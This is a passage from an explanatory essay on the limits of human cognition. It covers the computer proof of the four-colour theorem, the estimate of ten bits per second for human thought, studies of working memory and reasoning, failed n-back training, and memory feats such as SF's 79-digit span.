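Even if Deutsch is right, intelligence could still far exceed human ability. Turing's argument ignores the time and resources a computation needs, and a task that people could do in principle may lie outside what Bostrom calls their direct reach. Even a short delay matters when decisions are urgent. Halford mentioned the coordination of fire-fighting, in which a worker with too many variables to consider may simplify the problem and make the wrong decision, even if they could have made the right one with paper and more time.

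Universality also allows for large differences between people. Almost any literate adult could follow Turing's procedures, but very few would have discovered quantum mechanics, even with a good library and a very long life. If two universal explainers can differ that much, then people being universal explainers does not rule out something far better at explaining.

### A proof too long to check by hand

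The four-colour theorem is a good test of what paper and time can do. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. The plan of the proof is short:

1. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and choose the smallest one that does.
2. Show that this map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a particular list.
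3. Show that a map containing any of these arrangements cannot be the smallest, because there is a smaller one that also needs five colours.
4. This contradicts the first step, so no map needs five colours.

A mathematician can easily follow this plan. The difficulty is the length of the list, which contained well over a thousand arrangements in Appel and Haken's proof. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced it to 633 in their 1997 proof.

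For each arrangement, the computer has to consider the ways of colouring the ring of countries around it. The largest rings have 14 countries and 199,291 possible colourings, not counting those that only swap one colour for another. At one colouring a minute, eight hours a day, a person would need more than a year to check a single arrangement with a ring that size. A person who made one mistake in every 10,000 colourings would make about 20 mistakes along the way. Robertson and his colleagues noted that a person could verify any single step of their argument that the list is complete, but that checking all of it by hand would be too much work.

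Deutsch could reasonably count this as a human achievement. People devised the plan and wrote the programs, and they understand why a correct run proves the theorem. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program could verify every step. But computers, not patience, made up for human limits. People with computers may have no fixed ceiling, but we can infer little from that about how close unaided people are to the best possible performance.

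The theorem is less relevant to working memory than it seems, because the obstacles for people are the number of steps and the risk of error. A mathematician who could hold forty chunks in mind would still have to work through the colourings one by one. A larger working memory might help someone find a much shorter proof, but nobody knows whether one exists.

### Whether insight needs everything in mind at once

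Some mathematicians were unhappy with the computer proof of the four colour theorem because it gave them little sense of why four colours are enough. That kind of insight may require a person to think about many things at once, and this is the main objection to the idea that paper can replace working memory. A written note affects a person's thinking only when they read or remember it.

Suppose a researcher has 100 notes, and the solution depends on a connection between five of them. There are about 75 million ways to choose those five. If two or three of the right notes already look promising together, the researcher can build on them and find the rest. If no smaller group gives any hint, the researcher has to be lucky. Even with the right five on one page, someone who can relate only four things at once might not see the connection.

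The experiments support part of this reply. In Du and Sun's study, students could see all the data throughout but still made more mistakes when they had to relate more variables. So storing information outside the head does not remove the difficulty of relating it. The argument about splitting also supports the reply, since paper helps with the cakes only after someone has thought of the subtractions.

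But people solved these problems in about a minute, with no time to build new chunks. Scientists may work on a problem for years, and Halford and colleagues' example of force shows how much a series of small steps can achieve. A student can now learn those steps in a few lessons, but physicists took until the seventeenth century to find them. No experiment shows how much of that delay came from the size of their working memories.

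## The speed of human thought, put at ten bits per second

The limits described so far concern how much a person can hold in mind or relate at one time. People are also limited in their throughput, the speed at which they take in information and act on it. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate this speed at only about ten bits per second, whether people are typing, playing video games or memorizing cards. Their paper, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, was published in *Neuron* in December 2024.

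### Counting in bits

A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a choice between *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so four options carry two and eight carry three. Predictable results carry less. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, each toss provides only about 0.47 bits on average. For options with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Psychologists began measuring the speed of people's choices in bits per second in the 1950s. William Hick had participants respond to whichever of up to ten lamps lit up. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains, their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from two lamps to four slowed them about as much as going from four to eight. Zheng and Meister put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits per second, or a fifth of a second for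 each extra bit.

### A typist and a Rubik's cube

A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. If every letter and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry nearly five bits. But English is much more predictable than that. Anyone who has read "the typist copied the manuscr" knows the next three letters. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit once the reader takes the preceding text into account. That gives

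2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Expert typists do seem to depend on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

The typist's fingers might be what keeps the rate down. To check, Zheng and Meister turn to competitions in solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, which separate looking from moving. The competitor studies a scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023, Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 looking. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so he had to take in 65 bits. (The paper prints a number a thousand times smaller, but its 65 bits match the correct one.) The rate while he looked was therefore

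65 bits / 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

The rate over the remaining 7.3 seconds was about 9 bits per second. If hands were the bottleneck, looking should have taken much less time than moving. Meister makes the same point about speech in The Transmitter's interview with both authors, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*.

Cherry also had to memorize the cube as he looked at it, so memory could have limited his speed. Zheng and Meister respond by citing a contest in which people memorize a shuffled deck of cards and recall it only after five minutes. One record holder took in about 18 bits per second. Having to remember for longer evidently doesn't slow people down much, but neither contest measures perception separately from memorization.

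Their figures for other activities vary quite a lot:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Choosing a response to a lamp | about 5 |
| Quick, accurate arm movements | 10–12 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing drawings of objects | 30–50 |

Ten bits per second is thus an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two, and at least one contains a slip. They put expert Tetris players at 7 bits per second, but the inputs they list, 36 possible placements and three or four pieces a second, imply 16 to 21. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) reached a lower figure in a laboratory study, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them,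 and estimated that the processes that select information for conscious thought handle 3 to 4 bits per second. All of these rates are still very low.

### A billion bits in

The eyes take in far more. Zheng and Meister start with a single cone, one of the light-sensitive cells that people use for daylight vision. Its voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for noisy channels then gives its capacity:

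20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s

The six million cones in one eye could together carry about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion, which is 100 million times the ten bits per second of human behaviour.

The two rates in this ratio are measured differently. The typist's ten bits leave out everything predictable about the text, while the billion is the most that the cones could carry if the light on each one varied independently. In a real scene, neighbouring cones receive similar light, so their signals partly repeat each other. The eye removes some of this repetition, and Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. Using that figure instead of the billion lowers the ratio to ten million, which is still very large.

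Discarding most of the input also makes sense. A typist, for example, doesn't need to notice the grain of the paper or the exact shade of the ink. It is harder to explain why such a large brain produces so little output.

### One thing at a time

Zheng and Meister divide the brain's work between an "outer" and an "inner" brain. The outer brain handles the senses and muscles through millions of channels at once. The part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, for example, has about 10,000 modules, each analysing its own small patch of the scene. The inner brain combines the few bits that matter at the moment with goals and memories to decide what to do next.

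The inner brain seems to handle only one such job at a time. At a party, people can follow one conversation but not all the others at the same time, even though their ears receive them. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could think a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at ten bits per second. By the paper's figures, that would reduce the ratio from 100 million to 100,000.

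The best laboratory evidence for this bottleneck is the *psychological refractory period*, a delay in the second of two quick decisions made in succession. In a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Harold Pashler and James Johnston, people heard a tone and saw a letter 50, 100 or 400 milliseconds later. They had to respond to each as fast as they could. The shorter the gap, the longer they took to respond to the letter.

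An invented example shows why a queue would have this effect. Suppose that for each task it takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the stimulus, 200 to choose a response and 100 to make it. Suppose also that only the choosing has to wait its turn. The choice about the tone then ends 300 milliseconds after the tone sounds, and the times for the letter are:

| Gap between tone and letter | Wait before choosing | Time to respond to the letter |
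|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 550 ms |
| 100 ms | 100 ms | 500 ms |
| 400 ms | none | 400 ms |

Pashler and Johnston also dimmed some of the letters, which made them slower to perceive. Dimming delayed responses less when the gap was short, as expected if the queue is for choosing a response, since people could finish perceiving the letter while they waited. This suggests that people perceive the second stimulus while still busy with the first, but can't yet decide how to respond to it.

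Practice shortens the delay. Mark Van Selst, Eric Ruthruff and Johnston trained six people for 36 sessions in the late 1990s, and the delay fell from 353 milliseconds to about 40, disappearing entirely for one person. The pattern of the remaining delays still fitted a queue, in which practised choices take less time and so hold up the next one less. The bottleneck mainly affects unfamiliar decisions.

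It is unclear what in the brain causes this limit. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for limited resources, but Meister complains in The Transmitter that they rarely say which resource. The brain seems to have plenty of neurons. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic simulation of a circuit that makes simple decisions with 2,000 neurons, and a fruit fly manages flight, navigation and courtship with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 flies. For similar reasons, Soni and Frank doubted that a shortage of neurons limits working memory.

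The neurons may be there for switching between tasks. A driver looking from the road to the mirror to the speedometer needs different information from each and uses it differently. Zheng and Meister suggest that routing all this information might take up much of the inner brain, though they call a more specific version of the idea very speculative.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" also discusses an evolutionary explanation. The first brains probably steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. If human thought reuses the same circuits, it may have inherited this limit even when no movement is involved. An artificial mind would not have to inherit it, but a robot with one body would still have to settle on one action, and a mind that followed a thousand lines of thought at once would need some way to combine the results.

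### What counts as a meaningful choice

The estimate of ten bits per second depends on which differences in behaviour count. Zheng and Meister include only those that matter for the task, so they ignore whether a typist holds a key down for 91 milliseconds or 92. That is reasonable for typing, but a pianist's timing and force are part of the performance, so the same number of keystrokes could carry many more bits.

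The estimate for speech depends heavily on how the information is counted. The 39 bits per second in the table come from a study by the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) describes this as the rate for the sounds of speech and also cites an estimate of about 13 for the words. The rate for words is lower because a listener who can guess the next word learns little from hearing its sounds. Zheng and Meister also get 13, by applying the typing calculation to a speaker at 160 words a minute. They argue that 39 is too high because it includes much of the redundancy of language.

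A more serious omission is the control of the body. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be "vastly higher" if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He and Andrew Pruszynski replied to the estimate in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 with "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, cites their reply as an example of resistance to the estimate but still builds on the contrast between fast senses and slow behaviour.

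An invented example gives an idea of how much posture might add. Suppose a description of it covers ten groups of joints, with eight possible positions for each, and changes ten times a second. That takes

10 × log₂ 8 × 10 = 300 bits/s

The calculation treats every position as equally likely at every moment, although an arm can't jump from one place to another and joints tend to move together. The same method would give the typist nearly 50 bits per second instead of ten. The true figure for posture is probably well below 300, but it could easily be above ten.

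Sauerbrei's criticism is convincing against the claim that ten bits per second is the throughput of a whole person. It weakens the claim about deliberate thought much less, because balance belongs to what Zheng and Meister call the outer brain. Sauerbrei told the newspaper that he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so even in deliberate thought, a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible. A juror might weigh evidence for two weeks and then announce a verdict worth one bit, which reveals almost nothing about how much thinking went into it. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of a much richer inner life is largely an illusion, in which people mistake the many thoughts they could have next for thoughts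 they are having all at once. Their contests show that people are slow at using new information, but are weaker evidence about how fast someone can think about what they already know.

### Slow neurons and the hundred-step limit

The brain's components are slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, somewhat above Muehlhauser's figure, and the thinnest at about one metre per second. At the lower speed, a signal takes 150 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres through the brain, while an electrical signal in a wire covers that distance in about a billionth of a second. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average.

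In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used such facts to work out how the brain must compute. People can recognize a face or name an object in about half a second. If a neuron takes about five milliseconds to combine its inputs and pass on a result, there is time for only

500 ms / 5 ms = 100

steps in sequence. Computer programs of the time needed millions of steps for similar tasks. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do a huge amount of work in parallel at each step. Their limit applies only to fast mental acts. Someone with an hour to think can take many more steps, though they have to keep the intermediate results in working memory or on paper.

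This limit is clearly biological, because it follows from how long a neuron takes to respond. The rate of ten bits per second is harder to explain this way. Zheng and Meister estimate that a spike carries about two bits. A single neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second, so it can transmit about as much information as the whole person does. Slow neurons explain why a thought takes a noticeable time, but they don't explain why the brain doesn't have several thoughts at once.

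The body may have kept brains slow. Jiang notes that mammal brains have grown several thousandfold during evolution, but the frequencies of their rhythms have stayed much the same. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles are the reason, because commands have to reach them within a certain time and muscle proteins are similar in all mammals. If he is right, this would support the view that the speed of thought is an accident of biology.

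### What faster components would add

If every neuron in a person's brain worked a thousand times faster, the person would have the same thoughts in the same order, only sooner. Bostrom would call this speed superintelligence. The person could still hold only about four chunks of information in mind at once. The extra speed wouldn't correct mistaken beliefs either, so a child who believes that a tall glass always holds more than a wide one would still reach the wrong answer, though in a millisecond.

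Extra steps of thought help when someone already has a good use for them, such as checking a long calculation or trying every arrangement of a timetable. At a thousand times normal speed, an hour would allow almost six weeks of thinking. That would be a great advantage in an emergency, or when working on a proof that mostly takes patience. It would help much less if the person was missing a fact that only an experiment could reveal, or kept looking in the wrong place.

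A higher bit rate also doesn't mean better ideas. A typist copying out Einstein's first paper on relativity would have had a higher throughput than Einstein did when he wrote it. Zheng and Meister predict that machines will excel at every task people do, simply because computing power keeps growing. That is plausible for driving, where reacting sooner is often enough to avoid a crash. In science, however, someone first has to find a method worth speeding up, which is also the objection to Muehlhauser's comparison with arithmetic.

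Speed could still lead to better ideas indirectly, by letting a mind learn more. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in ten bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire less than four gigabytes. A mind a thousand times faster could take in the same amount in about five weeks. It might then find connections between subjects that nobody has had time to study together, if it could recognize which of the many possible connections were worth pursuing.

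## Whether more working memory makes a better reasoner

Unlike extra speed, a larger working memory might help someone who keeps losing track of a problem halfway through, because they could hold more of it in mind while they worked on it. Step 3 of the argument depends on something like this being true. Psychologists have looked for evidence by comparing people with different capacities, by keeping working memory busy while people reason, and by trying to enlarge it through training. Some have also compared people with chimpanzees.

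Most of the human studies measure *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning rather than by recalling stored knowledge. A common test is Raven's Progressive Matrices. A typical puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and the person chooses which of eight shapes completes the pattern.

### People who remember more also reason better

Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal put their conclusion in their title, *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990). They tested four groups of US Air Force recruits, of 412 to 723 people each. In one of the memory tasks, described in *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* (Kaufman, 2014), a computer briefly showed three letters, such as H, N, C, and then an instruction such as "add 4", which meant moving each letter four places forward in the alphabet to get L, R, G. The recruits also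 took reasoning tests, including verbal analogies and arithmetic problems. The correlation between working memory and reasoning was between 0.80 and 0.90 in every group, where 1 would mean that either one predicted the other exactly.

Later studies often found a weaker link, and in 2005 psychologists argued over how strong it really was. Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle averaged results from 86 samples. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway replied with 14 sets of data on fluid intelligence, and Klaus Oberauer and three colleagues reanalysed Ackerman's data. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, review all three. The last column is the square of the correlation:

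| Analysis | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman, Beier and Boyle | 0.48 | 23% |
| Kane, Hambrick and Conway | 0.72 | 52% |
| Oberauer and three colleagues | 0.85 | 72% |

*Shared variance* is the proportion of the differences between people on one measure that someone could predict from the other.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the analyses treat single tests. Ackerman's group averaged correlations between pairs of tests. Each test also depends on skills peculiar to it, such as being quick with letters, and these weaken the correlation. The other two groups estimated each ability from what several tests have in common. Suppose the abilities themselves correlate at 0.85, but only 56% of the variation in each test's scores comes from the ability behind it. Two single tests would then correlate at

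0.85 × √(0.56 × 0.56) ≈ 0.48

which is Ackerman's figure. So the low and high estimates may describe the same people. Even Oberauer's group did not think that working memory and intelligence were the same thing. They pointed out that verbal and numerical reasoning are partly separate abilities, while memory tasks with words and with numbers seem to measure a single one.

None of these figures shows that a good working memory causes good reasoning. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated only because both increase with age. Here the common cause could be effort, since people who try harder will do better on both kinds of test. Some of the overlap may also come from the tests themselves. Kyllonen and Christal had recruits calculate someone's average working day in a reasoning test and 8/4 in a memory task, so people who were good at arithmetic had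 an advantage in both. They also accepted that reasoning could influence working memory, rather than the reverse.

Working memory could affect reasoning even if the two shared little variance. Everyone needs oxygen to think, but blood oxygen varies so little among healthy people that it explains almost none of the differences in how well they reason. The correlations also come from people whose capacity ranges from about two chunks to six, so we can't use them to predict what a capacity of forty chunks would do for reasoning.

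Some researchers have compared easy and hard puzzles to find out why people with a large working memory do better. If the reason is that they can hold more of a puzzle in mind, the correlation between working memory and performance should be strongest for the puzzles with the most to hold. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2020) argue that this comparison can't settle the question, because the correlation need not rise with difficulty even if capacity is the cause. For example, when almost everyone fails a puzzle, there are few differences in performance to explain.

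### Keeping working memory busy

Hagemann's team took a more direct approach, asking 60 students at the University of Heidelberg to solve 18 of Raven's puzzles while a metronome ticked once a second. They randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group had to say a random digit at every tick, which takes constant attention because people easily fall into patterns. Another repeatedly counted from one to four, a third pressed four keys in turn, and the fourth ignored the metronome.

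The students who produced random digits solved fewer puzzles than the rest, a difference that accounted for about 15% of the variance in scores. Counting and pressing keys made no clear difference. In the second experiment of *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, another 60 students did the same extra tasks during three tests of working memory instead of the puzzles. The extra tasks accounted for about 40% of the variance in those scores. If reasoning were little more than working memory, the extra tasks should have affected the puzzles and the memory tests about equally.

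Noise may account for part of the gap, because the puzzle scores were less reliable than the memory scores. Correcting for this with the paper's reliability estimates would raise the figures to roughly a fifth and somewhat over two-fifths, which is still a large difference.

The experiment is good evidence that working memory contributes to reasoning, since people did worse when they had less of it available. It doesn't follow that they would do better with more than they normally have, because the benefit could level off at the normal amount.

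The students did worse when a second task kept demanding their attention, but not when they counted aloud, which occupies the part of working memory that stores words and sounds. Similarly, repeating digits backwards is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as repeating them forwards, although both require storing the digits. Oberauer, Süß and colleagues (2008), in *Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence*, attribute the link between working memory and intelligence to people's ability to build temporary relations between items, rather than to storage. This fits Oberauer's later argument that the limit applies to bindings.

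### Training with the n-back task

In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that memory training improved people's performance on reasoning problems they hadn't practised. Participants trained on the *dual n-back*. In a typical version, a square appears somewhere on a screen every three seconds while the person hears a letter. They press one key if the square is in the same place as it was *n* steps earlier, and another if the letter matches the one from *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, R, T, only the second K is a match, because the second T comes three steps after the first. The program raises *n* when someone does well and lowers it when they struggle, so the task stays hard.

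Different groups trained on the n-back task for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, for about 25 minutes a day, while control groups did no training. The trained participants improved more on tests of fluid intelligence, and those who trained for longer gained more. Training accounted for about 7% of the variance in final scores. The result attracted a lot of attention because n-back is very different from an intelligence test, and earlier attempts to raise adult intelligence had achieved little.

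Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, found several weaknesses in the research by Jaeggi's team. The team had combined four small studies, some with only seven or eight people in a group. The 8-day study used a different intelligence test from the others, and the 19-day study allowed 20 minutes for a test that the 12- and 17-day studies limited to 10. Only two of the four studies found a clear gain. And because the control groups had done nothing between the tests, the trained participants may have improved only because they expected more of themselves or tried harder.

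In their own trial, Redick and colleagues gave one group of young adults 20 sessions of dual n-back. A second group spent 20 sessions searching for a letter among similar shapes, a task that also got harder as people improved but depends little on working memory. A third group did no training. All 73 people included in the analysis took 17 tests of reasoning, memory and other abilities before, during and after the training period. Both trained groups became much better at what they had practised, but neither improved more than the untrained group on the 17 tests. The n-back group's scores fell slightly on six of the eight tests of fluid intelligence.

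These participants may have trained less successfully than Jaeggi's, but those in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* went from about 3-back to 5-back in 20 sessions, almost exactly as Jaeggi's had. They kept much of the skill for over six months but did not improve on tests of fluid intelligence or on other tests of working memory. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* also reports that dual n-back training had no advantage over processing-speed training in people aged 30 to 60.

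A 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and her colleagues combined 87 studies of working-memory training. Trainees gained about 0.8 standard deviations more than active control groups on tasks like the ones they had practised, and about 0.3 more on other tests of working memory. Their average advantage in reasoning, reading and arithmetic was less than 0.1 standard deviations, equivalent to under 1.5 points on an IQ scale.

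The choice of control group may explain some of the earlier success. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* cites a meta-analysis in which n-back training improved reasoning by 0.44 standard deviations (nearly 7 IQ points) compared with people who did nothing, but by only 0.06 (less than 1 point) compared with people who did some other activity. However, in the paper's own trial, both kinds of control group performed about equally well, so participants' expectations may not be the whole explanation. Some studies still report a benefit, including *Improving fluid intelligence of children through working memory training* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022), which studied 40 children, but its control group did no training.

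### What the failed training leaves open

These results are strong evidence against n-back training as a way to become more intelligent, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a larger working memory would help. The training may raise test scores without enlarging working memory, just as memorizing the letters on an optician's chart raises someone's score without improving their eyesight.

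People can probably improve at n-back in a similar way. Cowan leaves the task out of his estimates of capacity because people must keep updating which items are the latest *n*, as well as remember them. Someone could reach a higher level by finding a better way to update, without any increase in capacity. In Jaeggi's study, participants improved at repeating digits but not at reading span, a standard test in which people remember words while reading sentences. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis that found noteworthy gains only on other n-back tasks. A real increase in capacity should have improved performance on a wider range of tasks.

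The average gain of 0.3 standard deviations on other memory tests is harder to dismiss. Suppose it was a real increase in capacity, and the whole correlation of 0.85 exists because capacity determines how well people reason. Then reasoning should have improved by about

0.85 × 0.3 ≈ 0.26 standard deviations

or nearly 4 IQ points. The actual gain was less than half of that. Either the trainees had mostly learned skills that several memory tests have in common, or capacity affects reasoning less than the correlation suggests. A treatment that clearly enlarged working memory could decide between these, but nobody has one. For now, the experiment with random digits is better evidence for step 3 than any training study, and it only involved taking working memory away.

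### A chimpanzee who beat the students

Researchers could also study a larger working memory by finding an animal that has one. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University seemed to have found such an animal in Ayumu, a five-year-old chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared scattered across a touchscreen, and then white squares covered them. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath.

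When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, the chimpanzee Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which leaves hardly any time to move the eyes around the screen, the students' accuracy fell to about 40%, while Ayumu did as well as before. If a chimpanzee had a better working memory than a student, working memory would not be enough for good reasoning.

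But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns showed that two people could match his accuracy after practice. The following year, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two practised students did substantially better than he had. The task may also depend more on speed than on capacity. Five numerals is only slightly more than people can usually hold in mind, and the students kept up with Ayumu when they had longer to look. Other evidence suggests that chimpanzees have less working memory than people. In 2008, the anthropologist Dwight Read estimated that they can relate only two or three things at once, based partly on the fact that young chimpanzees take years to learn to crack a nut with a stone on an anvil, and some never do.

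Matsuzawa explains Ayumu's performance with the *cognitive trade-off hypothesis*. He suggests that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had an excellent memory for things seen briefly, and that humans lost much of it as their brains became specialized for language. A chimpanzee might need to count the rivals in a tree at a glance, while a human could gain more by describing them to others.

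In *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who studies learning in children and machines, suggests that the small size of human working memory may itself have pushed people to develop language and other tools for thinking. Matsuzawa's hypothesis is instead that memory and language compete for the same brain. Oudeyer presents his idea as an intuition and bases it partly on the claim that the numeral task is impossible for humans, which the practised students disproved. Their results also weaken Matsuzawa's hypothesis, because they remove the main reason to think that humans lost any memory capacity.

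Neither version would show that intelligence requires a small working memory. A trade-off within a brain of limited size would support step 2, because the limit would then be a result of evolutionary history. A machine could have room for both abilities. Even if limited memory led people to invent language, a mind with plenty of memory could learn it from them, just as children learn to read without inventing writing.

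### Whether the limits do useful work

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths gives a broader account of how three limits shape human intelligence. People have limited time, since even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience. Their computation is limited to one brain each, and their communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. He argues that people therefore had to become good at learning from a few examples, dividing problems into parts, and sharing knowledge through language and teaching.

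Machines can avoid some human constraints. Griffiths notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from so much text that a person would need more than 5,000 years to speak it all. People have to learn from far fewer examples, because someone who needed thousands to recognize a tiger would not survive long enough to see them. Griffiths expects machines to need such human abilities where they face similar constraints, as a space probe does with little power and a slow connection to Earth, but he doesn't claim that every intelligent system needs them.

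Griffiths's account of subgoals is the most relevant to working memory. The fastest human solvers of a Rubik's cube use about 50 moves and pass through intermediate stages, such as completing one side. Any starting position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. Griffiths argues that a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal and would not need subgoals.

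Even the Rubik's Cube has too many arrangements to search one at a time. To prove in 2010 that 20 moves are always enough to solve it, Tomas Rokicki and his colleagues divided the arrangements into about two billion groups and used symmetry to avoid dealing with most of them. The proof still took about 35 years of processing time, spread over many computers. Any physical mind will meet problems too large to tackle whole and will have to find ways to divide them, but this doesn't mean it must start dividing at four variables.

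In 1990 the linguist and psychologist Elissa Newport argued that a small working memory helps children learn language, an idea known as "less is more". People who learn a language as children usually end up with better grammar than those who start as adults, although adults can remember more at once. In her account, children take in only small pieces of what they hear, so they are more likely to discover the parts that words and sentences are made of. Adults may store whole phrases without analysing them. Similarly, Newport found that people who had learned American Sign Language late often used complex signs as fixed wholes.

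Taking in only part of a word could help a learner by leaving fewer pairings of sound and meaning to consider. Suppose a word has three parts of sound and three parts of meaning. A learner who takes in the whole word could pair any of seven combinations of sounds with any of seven combinations of meanings, which gives 49 possible pairings. A learner who catches one sound and one meaning has only one pairing to consider. That pairing may be wrong, but the correct pairings should turn up more often as the learner hears more words.

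Experiments with neural networks have given mixed results. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman found that a network could learn sentences with several clauses if its memory started small and gradually grew, but failed if it had its full memory from the beginning. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found in similar experiments in 1999 that starting small gave no advantage, and could be harmful when the sentences were more like real language. The timing of language learning in people also fits poorly with Newport's view. In 2018, Joshua Hartshorne and his colleagues estimated from a survey of about 670,000 people that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about 17, by which age most of the growth in working memory is over.

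If Newport is right about children, a small memory helps them because it makes them concentrate on small pieces of language. A learner with a larger memory could do this deliberately, for example by studying short phrases before long ones. Language models learn grammar while processing thousands of words at once, although they need far more text than a child hears. So a small memory might help a learner with little data and poor control over its attention, without being necessary for learning in general.

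Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist who became a professional memory performer, is a more troubling case. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied him for about thirty years, starting in the 1920s, and found no clear limit to what he could remember. He could memorize lists of 70 words or numbers and repeat some of the lists more than fifteen years later. But words called up such vivid images that he had trouble following the general meaning of a passage, and abstract ideas such as "nothing" confused him. Luria once gave him a table of numbers whose first three rows were 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5 and 3 4 5 6. Shereshevsky memorized it as he would any other table, without noticing the pattern.

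His case is weak evidence that people need to forget details in order to think in general terms. He was unusual in how long he retained things and how vividly he imagined them, which is different from being able to relate many chunks at once, and he was only one person. In large groups, people with greater working-memory capacity tend to be better at abstract reasoning.

Keeping details also doesn't prevent a mind from summarizing them. A weather service can store every temperature reading and still calculate the average for July, then later use the same readings to answer a question nobody had thought of when they were taken. A mind that remembered everything would still need to tell which details mattered. Shereshevsky seems to have been poor at this, and a worse memory could have helped him only by discarding some details for him.

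## The student who learned to repeat 79 digits, and champion calculators

With enough practice, someone with an ordinary memory can memorise lists of 70 numbers, as Shereshevsky did. In May 1978, the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson began training Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University whom their papers call SF. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes him as about as typical a student as they could have hoped to find. At first he could repeat seven digits. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, as he, Chase and Ericsson reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980).

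In each session, an experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. He also described what he had been thinking, which is how the researchers learned his method.

### Hearing digits as running times

Like most people, SF spent the first few days repeating the digits to himself, then trying to set aside one or two groups of three while he rehearsed the rest, which got him to eight or nine digits. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped past ten because he had started to hear the digits as running times.

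SF was a very good long-distance runner and knew many running times. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, give some of his codes. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. 893 can't be a time, since no minute has 93 seconds, so he remembered it as the age of a very old man.

Suppose the experimenter reads the list 349219468933575810. SF has decided in advance to split it into two groups of four, two groups of three and a remainder. The list is invented, but the codes follow the ones in the researchers' papers:

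| Digits | Code | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 3492 | a mile in 3:49.2, near the world record | first group of four |
| 1946 | the year after the Second World War | second group of four |
| 893 | a man aged 89.3 | first group of three |
| 357 | a mile in 3:57, just under four minutes | second group of three |
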